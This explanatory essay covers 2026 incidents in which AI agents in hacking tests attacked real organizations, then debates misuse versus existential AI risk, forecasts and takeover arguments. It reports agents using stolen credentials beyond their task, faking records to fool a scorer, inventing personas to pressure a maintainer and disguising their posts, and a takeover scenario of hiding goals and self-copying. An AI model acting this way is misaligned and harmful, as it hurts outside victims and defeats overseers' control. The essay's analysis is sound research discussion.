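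Some agents, however, did not just chase their own scores. They volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results might help others. One hesitated because it had a very large budget of working time left, but it had already seen its flag in a way it thought would disqualify it, and it concluded, "Sacrifice rational." OpenAI believes that this cooperation began in training, where agents worked together through an official tool, and that they then carried the habit over to channels nobody had approved.

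The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One did so and then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One decided not to take part because the activity was malicious. Another blocked a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people into giving access). A third kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

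About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that agents had faked, although the fakes METR found were small tests of a technique for fooling the automated scorer. Agents gave harmless descriptions to malicious files they uploaded to Hugging Face. Reasoning about hiding from people was rare and weak in the transcripts.

METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI, and the transcripts were so long that they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. This most weakens the findings that something was rare or absent, such as attempts to deceive people. METR's estimate of 700 attackers also depends partly on this AI analysis. The evidence for the intrusion itself is stronger, because OpenAI and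 Hugging Face each had their own records of it.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, where the task is to break into a fictional target. Anthropic had told the models that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the exercises.

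Four of the six runs attacked the same organization, because the fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognized in its reasoning that the system was real but carried on, twice on the assumption that the real company must be part of the exercise.

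In another exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model noted in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026.

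In the last case, an internal test model scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. That description is fair for the second and third cases, in which the models mostly held a false belief that Anthropic had given them, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well. Anthropic also notes that only the newest of the three models stopped by itself. This may be a sign of progress, but the comparison is weak because the three exercises were different.

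### The British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent based on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

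AISI noticed the activity on July 28, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that figure is almost no guide to how often such things happen in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and had the developers' filters against hacking turned off. Mistakes in some of the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. The agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet", according to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

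The 8% is not a stable rate even for this test. Nine of the ten cases came from Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), one came from GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs, and none came from the other five models' 44 runs combined. The runs also were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Anthropic's review found a much lower rate, about one run in 23,500, but it counted only successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts.

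### Was any of this malice?

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. That is hard to reconcile with the suspicion of some commentators, noted by Pinsent Masons, that it was a publicity stunt to show off the new models' power.

None of the investigations found an agent that aimed to hurt someone. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI calls the models' actions a by-product of trying to solve the exercises. The paperclip maker is the closest of the cases set out at the start, though these agents had far less power and pursued a test score instead of paperclips. The paperclip maker bears no malice either, so the lack of malice here is only mildly reassuring about future systems.

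People who agree on this can still disagree about why the agents acted as they did. One explanation is that training taught the models to get a high score by whatever means worked. OpenAI calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" in its summary of the incident, and traces some of the behavior to rewards in its technical report. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Such probing of forbidden infrastructure became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

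The other explanation is that the tests were at fault. The testers told models to hack, gave them tasks that were sometimes impossible, and in Anthropic's case told them that nothing around them was real. There is good evidence for this too. On the OpenAI message board, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed were among the 22% that no model had ever solved. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of its public products.

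Both explanations can be true, since a faulty test may bring out a habit that training created. But the hacking assignments seem to explain less than the impossible tasks do. On May 8, two months before the attack, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet but could not open the linked files. It tried to break through to the internet to get them, although nobody had asked it to hack anything. Impossible tasks don't explain every case either, because AISI saw unsanctioned actions in some runs where the agent had all it needed to solve the exercise properly.

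Experiments could separate the two. Researchers could give the same models solvable tasks and tell them clearly which systems are off limits and that those systems are real. If the attacks stopped, faulty tests would explain most of what happened. If they continued, the problem would lie mainly in what the models had learned. Signs of malice would be different, such as agents doing damage that didn't improve their score, or choosing the more harmful of two equally effective ways to reach a goal.

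METR has asked for roughly this kind of inquiry. According to The Decoder, METR's questions include whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered neither question. METR's staff could not run the research model themselves, and OpenAI has since encrypted it and closed it to research. Anthropic and AISI also said they were arranging reviews with METR, and Anthropic's was to include some access to the models involved.

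### What ended the attacks

Ordinary security work dealt with most of these incidents. Hugging Face revoked credentials, AISI shut down its machines, and the software registry's automatic checks removed the malicious package. A volunteer stopped the worst of the British cases by refusing to approve suspicious code. Nobody needed a more powerful AI or any force beyond what a company's security staff can use.

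Detection was much weaker. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, the earliest of which dated from April. OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. In the meantime, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access inside the company. AISI writes that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

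The defenders also had an advantage they might not have again, because the agents ran on computers that the testers controlled. Once staff understood what was happening, they could switch the agents off. An AI that had spread to machines across the internet would be much harder to stop, and governments would need different emergency plans.

These agents were also far from superintelligent. They could find unknown flaws in widely used software, but they made basic mistakes when working together. One agent announced a plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent. Another accidentally posted under the wrong name and triggered something nobody had intended. The agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. Hundreds of them also spent days looking for a general way past a check that did not exist, and by July 13 they still had not found one.

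## Should the likelier harm or the larger one come first?

Some people would put misuse first because it has a much longer record of harm than AI that attacks without being told to, and because no superintelligence exists yet. Others would put strong AI first because they think the record is a poor guide, since a disaster that ended humanity would leave nobody to learn from it.

### The case for putting misuse first

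In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people, including leading AI scientists and company heads, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely to cause any harm people fear from a rogue AI, and could do so much sooner.

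The argument is strong where a person can supply what the AI lacks. An AI that can design a virus but has no laboratory becomes dangerous when someone with a laboratory uses it. The delay between human and machine attackers may be short, however. The first unrequested break-in by Anthropic's own models came only about seven months after the spying campaign that the company detected in September 2025. The argument also applies only to harms that someone wants. Plenty of people want money and a few want mass death, but hardly anyone wants machines to take permanent control from all humans, so there may be no earlier human attempt at it.

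Lazar and his co-authors also argued that people can study and control existing systems, their immediate successors and the institutions around them. They asked why anyone should trust society to handle future AI if it won't do the hard work on the AI it has. They added that many of the signatories ran AI companies and that the rules these leaders proposed could entrench their own power. That is a good reason to ask who gains from a rule, but it doesn't affect the size of the risk.

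Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, add that there would be time to react. AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and networks. Before it could do without people, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and people could intervene at each major step. They could also intervene if an AI was going to be given control of weapons of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues think that a superintelligence that still needed humans would recognize this and try to preserve them.

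Checkpoints help only if people notice them and stop. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, but restarted the tests anyway. An economy without workers would be much harder to overlook than a message board in a software service, but by the time it was visible, many companies would have a stake in it.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) took a middle position, recommending that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent risks while accepting that they would eventually have to face existential ones. It argued that they had plenty of time because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician. Evidence from 2026 has made that claim out of date. The paper also claimed that AI models do nothing unless humans tell them to. The agents of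 2026 were working on tasks that people had set, but they attacked outsiders without being told to. The recommendation could still be right, but it now needs a different argument for why there is time.

A more durable reason to expect misuse first is that AI progress has been uneven. Transformer predicts that if this continues, the first risks to whole societies will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre in the rest. It adds that these risks coming first is no reason to stop worrying about AGI.

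### The case for putting strong AI first

Researchers call a catastrophe existential if it kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Societies usually make technologies safe by trial and error. For example, banks add checks after a wave of fraud, and health services improve after an epidemic. But precautions against an existential catastrophe have to work the first time, because humanity would have no chance to recover and improve them.

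On this view, preparation also can't wait for proof. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the argument widely known. His case rests on the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI rapidly improves itself, and on the need to work on the problem beforehand. Many critics answered that superintelligent machines were a long way off. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) points out that this misses his argument, since Bostrom says in his preface that he is not claiming a breakthrough is close.

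The mere possibility of a hostile superintelligence is a weak reason to prepare for one now, because many disasters are possible. The case is much stronger if preparation takes longer than the warning lasts. Suppose learning to control a superintelligence takes twenty years of research, and clear signs of danger appear only two years ahead. Anyone who waits for the signs will be eighteen years late. If the research takes one year, it can start when the signs appear and still finish in time. The urgency of the work depends on the gap between the research time and the warning time, and nobody knows how long either will be.

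### An illustrative calculation

A common way to compare a likely harm with a larger one is to multiply each possible number of deaths by its probability, which gives the expected deaths. The figures here are invented to show the method.

Suppose that AI misuse kills 10,000 people every year for certain. There are about 8 billion people, so a yearly extinction risk of *p* means 8 billion × *p* expected deaths a year. The expected deaths are equal when *p* is 10,000 divided by 8 billion, or about 1 in 800,000. If the yearly risk is higher than that, extinction is the larger danger in expected deaths.

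Where to put effort depends on how easily each danger can be reduced as well as on its size, and some dangers are much easier to reduce than others. Suppose that a certain budget spent on misuse would prevent 100 of the 10,000 deaths, and that the yearly risk of extinction from AI is 0.1%, which amounts to 8 million expected deaths a year. To match the 100 lives, the same budget would have to cut the extinction risk by 100 parts in 8 million, or 0.00125% of its starting level. That would lower the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.09999875%.

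A yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 5% over fifty years. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports that 5% was also the median answer when an often-cited survey asked machine learning researchers how likely human-level AI was to lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Many people in the field would therefore find the example's figure reasonable, and on that figure strong AI seems to come first by a wide margin.

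Counting future generations would favor the larger harm even more. If extinction also prevented 72 billion future lives, and each counted as much as a life today, the loss would be ten times as large and the break-even risk would fall to 1 in 8 million.

### Why the arithmetic does not settle the matter

The calculation is correct, but nobody has measured the numbers that go into it. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 reply, returned to the subject with Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay describes two sound ways to get a probability. An insurer counts past car accidents, and a poker player works from an exact model of the deck. Extinction from AI has no past cases and no exact model, so forecasters give personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

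These differences change which harm should come first. If the yearly risk is one in a million, spending the budget on it has to cut it by 1.25% to match the 100 lives the misuse program would save. If the risk is one in a billion, it amounts to 8 expected deaths a year, so even eliminating it would save fewer people than the misuse program.

The effect of efforts to reduce the risk is just as uncertain, and they might not help at all. A rule that limits powerful AI to a few companies might make a runaway system less likely, or it might leave everyone dependent on one flawed model. Suppose such a rule would either lower the 0.1% risk by one hundredth of its size or raise it by the same amount. If the rule is 51% likely to help and 49% likely to harm, it saves 1,600 expected lives a year. If those odds are reversed, it causes 1,600 expected deaths a year. Both figures are much larger than the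 100 lives from the misuse budget, but a two-point change in somebody's guess determines whether the rule is expected to save lives or cause deaths.

Richards and colleagues compare the argument for prioritizing vast but very unlikely harms to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a small chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. If a harm is infinite, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else. The same reasoning would support endless other precautions, some of which contradict each other. When a probability is as low as one in a billion, the chance that the estimator has made a mistake is far greater than the probability itself, so the expected harm calculated from it mostly reflects the mistake.

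This objection is strong against the claim that any chance of extinction, however remote, must come first, but weak against someone who puts the chance at 5% over fifty years, since people buy insurance against much less likely events. The main dispute is whether the 5% estimate is credible.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could resolve the uncertainty about it. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurement resolved the question. They think AI research could similarly show whether the true risk of a paperclip maker is zero. Nuclear war is different, because more observation today would not reveal whether leaders will start one in ten years. They expect the risk from misalignment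 to be low because companies try systems out on small tasks before trusting them with important ones. A company would never give a more responsible job to a robot that tried to steal paperclips when told to fetch them as fast as possible.

The comparison supports more preparation than the word "speculative" implies, because astronomers responded to the 2% estimate by pointing more telescopes at the asteroid. Similar observation of AI has begun, and the early results are mixed. OpenAI shut down its research model, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but only after the attack on Hugging Face. Training had also rewarded some of the behavior instead of removing it.

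The example also treats misuse as a steady, limited loss, which is unfair to those who would put it first. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses AI to start an epidemic that kills 100 million people. That adds 100,000 expected deaths a year, ten times the certain 10,000. Most of the expected harm from misuse would then come from a disaster that has never happened, and the estimate would be about as shaky as the one for strong AI. So a preference for well-documented harms favors work on fraud and abuse images over work on engineered viruses, even though both address misuse.

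### Could smaller harms add up to an existential one?

The choice between a likely harm and a large one assumes that the likely harms stay small, which Kasirzadeh (2024) questions in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She contrasts "decisive" risk, the familiar story of a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares accumulative risk to greenhouse gas emissions, which are each minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

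She describes four steps by which this might happen. A small disturbance occurs, such as a bug in one model. It spreads to systems that depend on that model, and these amplify it, as when each program builds on the previous one's error. Finally the whole network passes a threshold and changes state abruptly. Financial markets and electricity grids already fail this way sometimes, when one trading error or broken power station sets off a chain of others.

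She illustrates it by imagining the world of 2040. Fake images and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals control networks of hacked household devices that can attack power grids, and small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier germs. Governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People might manage any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder. For example, a government that nobody believes will struggle to run a quarantine.

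The scenario shows that the idea is coherent, not that it is likely. Kasirzadeh does not try to locate the critical thresholds. The climate comparison is also imperfect, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, while societies often repair the damage from crime and adapt to new kinds. She allows for partial recoveries but assumes an overall trend toward fragility. Whether harms accumulate probably depends on the kind of harm. Money stolen this year doesn't make theft easier next year, but a surveillance system built this year may still exist in twenty years and can be used against the people who would have dismantled it.

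Even a small chance that these harms accumulate would change the illustrative calculation. If the misuse that kills 10,000 people a year also adds 1 in 800,000 to the yearly risk of extinction, its expected deaths per year double. Someone who cares only about extinction would then have a reason to work on misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor think accumulative risk roughly matches their own concerns, which include inequality, concentrated power and weakened democracy. But unlike Kasirzadeh, they think these harms are unlikely to be existential, though still extremely serious, and worry less about cyberattackers than about companies and other institutions using AI to advance their interests in ordinary ways.

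### How much depends on timing

The 2023 fast.ai reply to the extinction statement suggested that most signatories expected runaway AI to be some way off and to need an unforeseeable scientific advance. If strong AI is decades away, there is a good case for dealing with present harms now and learning from them. If it is a year or two away, that case largely disappears, because any useful work on controlling it has to happen immediately.

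Forecasts in 2026 include both possibilities. The fastest well-known ones come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

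By August the project was using three methods to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. One extrapolated how much AI speeds up programmers, another used AI companies' revenue, and the third used the length of tasks that AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that all three methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the same three people chose the main parameters for every method and acknowledged that they might have been biased toward their existing views.

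Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecasting that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expects the fastest progress, had previously given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group published quickly and warned that its modeling might contain errors, but thought any errors were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusion.

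Others who accept the new evidence are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause.

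Much later dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding forecasting record. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median dates for AGI were still around the middle of the century.

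| Forecast | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 (Halstead) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Zvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
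| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it arrives before 2100 |

The forecasts differ partly because the groups define their milestones differently. An AI could replace software engineers years before it outdid nearly all lawyers, teachers and managers, and none of these milestones is superintelligence. The groups also disagree about speed, since the AI Futures Project expects automated research to accelerate all later progress. The institute surveyed its panelists in April and May, before METR estimated Anthropic's pace, so they might answer differently now.

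The AI Futures Project's forecasts are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. They are estimates of what is technically feasible, so a delay caused by a pause would not show that they were mistaken. This matters for priorities because people could choose to slow AI down and have more time than the forecasts suggest.

A forecast that moves by more than a year between August and November is an unreliable basis for a long-term budget. Zvi sensibly concludes that a good plan has to work whether superintelligence comes in 2027 or later. A government that followed his advice would first protect itself against dangers that could arrive soon, whether from people or machines, and would avoid spending everything on the assumption that the world will change next year.

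### Does one worry distract from the other?

Critics of the focus on extinction often say that it distracts from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes, urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Richards and colleagues argue that this distraction occurs because legislatures pass a limited number of laws, researchers can study only so many problems, and people copy each other in deciding what to think about. They also claim that putting existential risk first may weaken work on known harms, but that the reverse is not true.

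Attention is limited, so time spent on either present or future harms is time not spent on the other. A researcher who spends a year on biased hiring software isn't spending it on controlling a superintelligence. Putting present harms first would avoid this trade-off only if that work also protected against future ones. Some of it does, but a better fraud filter would do little against an AI that had escaped its developer.

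Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the charge in three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines and opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style stayed constant. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

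People who read extinction headlines generally did not rate immediate harms lower than the control group did, which suggests the headlines did not distract them from those harms. On a five-point scale, the headlines raised belief that AI could cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Belief that it could cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, though the 0.12 rise could easily be chance.

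One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

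Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally on a scale from 1 to 10. This is surprising because existential harms could include everyone's death, and it means participants weren't basing their ratings on expected deaths.

The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about deepfakes or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about the groups that Richards and colleagues had in mind. A reader can report more concern about both kinds of risk, but a minister who has time for only one bill must choose between them. Answers given just after reading also can't show the effect of years of coverage. Someone could test whether concern about extinction diverts resources from present harms by tracking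 grants, bills and staff time before and after extinction became a prominent topic.

Work on existential risk has, in at least one case, helped fund research on present AI. Undark noted in 2017 that critics had offered no evidence of distraction, and pointed to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, which studies both present and future AI. The centre started with $13 million, secured largely through the work of a sister organization on existential risk. This is a single case, and the money might otherwise have gone to something useful too.

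Campaigners who fear extinction may also have reason to talk about nearer dangers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the threat to their own lives. Concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, critics who fear that talk of extinction takes up public attention overestimate its effect, and so do advocates who hope it will win support.

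### Where the two concerns want the same measures

Some measures reduce both dangers, so governments can adopt them without agreeing on which matters more. One is protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. A spy or criminal who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The same protection would make it harder for a misaligned AI to copy itself to outside computers. In *AI 2027*, the leading company has enough security by mid-2026 to resist major criminal groups and disgruntled employees. The AI Futures Project now judges that OpenAI and Anthropic have not reached that level because they are not yet secure against current AI agents, though their protection of the weights alone may be better.

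Monitoring helps in a similar way. Anthropic's monitoring detected state hackers among its customers, and the British institute's security alerts detected agents acting against outsiders. In both cases, noticing the unusual activity mattered more than knowing whether a person or a program had started it.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend this to defenses outside the model. An AI that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud, so they would put the main protection in email filters, web browsers and the systems that attackers try to enter. They expect the same defenses to protect against misaligned AI. This seems right for AI about as capable as today's, but it becomes less certain as the attacker becomes more capable than the people and software defending the system.

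They also list "no regret" policies that should help whichever view of AI is right. These include early-warning systems, mandatory reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and help for defenders who want to use AI. None of these requires an estimate of the probability of extinction. A government that gave both concerns equal weight could start on all of them immediately.

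### Where they pull apart

The hardest conflict is over who should have powerful AI. If the main danger is a superintelligence that escapes control, it makes sense to let very few organizations build such systems and to have governments watch them closely. Licences for developers, export controls on chips and a ban on publishing model weights would all help. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation, after the policy for nuclear weapons.

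They would reject it and aim for resilience, which means helping society withstand attacks and accidents whoever causes them. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. On that view, the main danger is people using AI for their own ends, and the best protection is many defenders with good tools and no single point of failure. In the 2000s, worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. A world that ran on two or three AI models could be vulnerable for the same reason. They also doubt governments could enforce the limits, since the knowledge is already widespread, training costs keep falling and criminals would ignore licensing rules.

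Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that each approach can make the other danger worse. Limiting AI to a few companies concentrates power, which in the wrong hands produces the dictator with an obedient AI. Giving everyone strong models helps defenders and independent researchers, but could also release a system that nobody can control. They think compromise is unlikely to work, because combining half of each policy may protect against neither danger.

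Even among misuses of AI, the better defence depends on how much damage one success can do. Resilience is clearly better than restricting access to models against thousands of fraudsters, since no licence will stop them all and each one does limited damage. Someone who wants to start an epidemic needs to succeed only once, so keeping the most capable biological models out of reach looks much more attractive. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop such a person from buying the materials and equipment. That could work against an amateur who has to order everything, but it would work less well against a state laboratory that already has what it needs.

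They recommend that policymakers cautiously promote competition and open models for now, and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. This is good advice for many policies, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, because anyone may have kept a copy. A legislature can repeal a licensing law, although the companies it protected will probably fight to keep it. Someone who is unsure which danger is greater therefore has a reason to delay releasing the most capable models until there is better evidence about what they can do, even if most other AI should stay widely available.

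## Why might a hostile superintelligence be beyond conventional force?

OpenAI could switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they ran on its own computers. People who think force would fail against a superintelligence have a different situation in mind, in which the AI has prepared for the conflict and no longer depends on machines that its opponents can switch off. Their argument has five premises:

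1. The AI expects people to oppose its goals, and to shut it down or retrain it if they discover them.
2. It therefore behaves well until it is strong enough to win.
3. It makes many copies of itself, including some on computers that its developers don't control.
4. It acquires money, hardware and human helpers.
5. When it finally acts openly, it moves faster than people can respond.

If all five premises hold, governments will still be able to drop bombs and cut power, but they may have no useful target. The AI would then have the decisive strategic advantage that Bostrom describes. Some of the premises are much better supported than others.

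### Does intelligence bring power?

Bostrom's own argument starts from what he calls cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter of his book that covers them, lists six: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. An AI need not start with all of them, since one that was very good at AI research could build the others. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization. An AI with superpowers in strategy, hacking and weapons research would therefore beat the world's armies almost by definition, but it is harder to show that any AI would gain those superpowers.

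In his scenario, a "seed AI" gradually takes over the work of improving itself and sets off an intelligence explosion. The AI then prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping if necessary. Finally, it carries out its plan openly, perhaps killing people at the start to remove opposition. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a similarly bleak view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A researcher quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* cites the book's account of how a rogue AI could destroy humanity quickly, and contrasts this with a slower route in which people gradually lose control.

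In a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the first step of the argument. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans a spectacular gain in physical power, so a further increase could do the same for AI. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, Davis replied that a much larger increase had come before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing a human to a human facing a mouse. Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants are far cleverer than mice but don't rule them.

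Davis is right that intelligence doesn't turn into power at a fixed rate. People 20,000 years ago had brains much like ours but lived with stone tools and fire. Most of the difference since then comes from knowledge passed down through generations, and participants in the reading group suggested that this ability to transmit culture made humans powerful more than general intelligence did. AI would be unusually good at passing on knowledge, because a new copy starts with everything the original had learned, while a child needs about twenty years to learn what an adult knows. Davis's objection is therefore stronger against the idea of a single brilliant machine than against the idea of a large population of competent ones.

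### How many copies could there be?

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, makes the best-known argument that AIs could defeat humanity through sheer numbers. He assumes that the AIs can do anything a person working remotely can do, but nothing cleverer, and that they cooperate to overthrow humanity. He leaves the question of why they would do so for later. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down our civilization using only the internet.

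The size of this population depends on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing a human-level AI might need by comparing it with the brain. He assumed that:

- the first human-level AI arrives around 2036 as a single trained system;
- training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations;
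- running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, a tenth of the report's central estimate.

Dividing the total computation used in training by the computation needed to run one copy for a second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years. The computing power that trained the AI could therefore run roughly 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the size of the United States armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money and rent more hardware, which could soon increase their number to billions.

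The result is very sensitive to the two inputs:

| Operations to train the AI | Copies for a year at 10¹³ operations a second each | At 10¹⁴ | At 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 3.2 million | 320,000 | 32,000 |
| 10²⁸ | 32 million | 3.2 million | 320,000 |
| 10³⁰ | 3.2 billion | 320 million | 32 million |

Faster chips speed up training and running equally, so they don't change these figures by themselves. They can change them indirectly, by letting a company afford a larger training run or finish one sooner. If training takes four months instead of a year, the same machines can run three times as many copies at once, or about 950 million on Karnofsky's assumptions.

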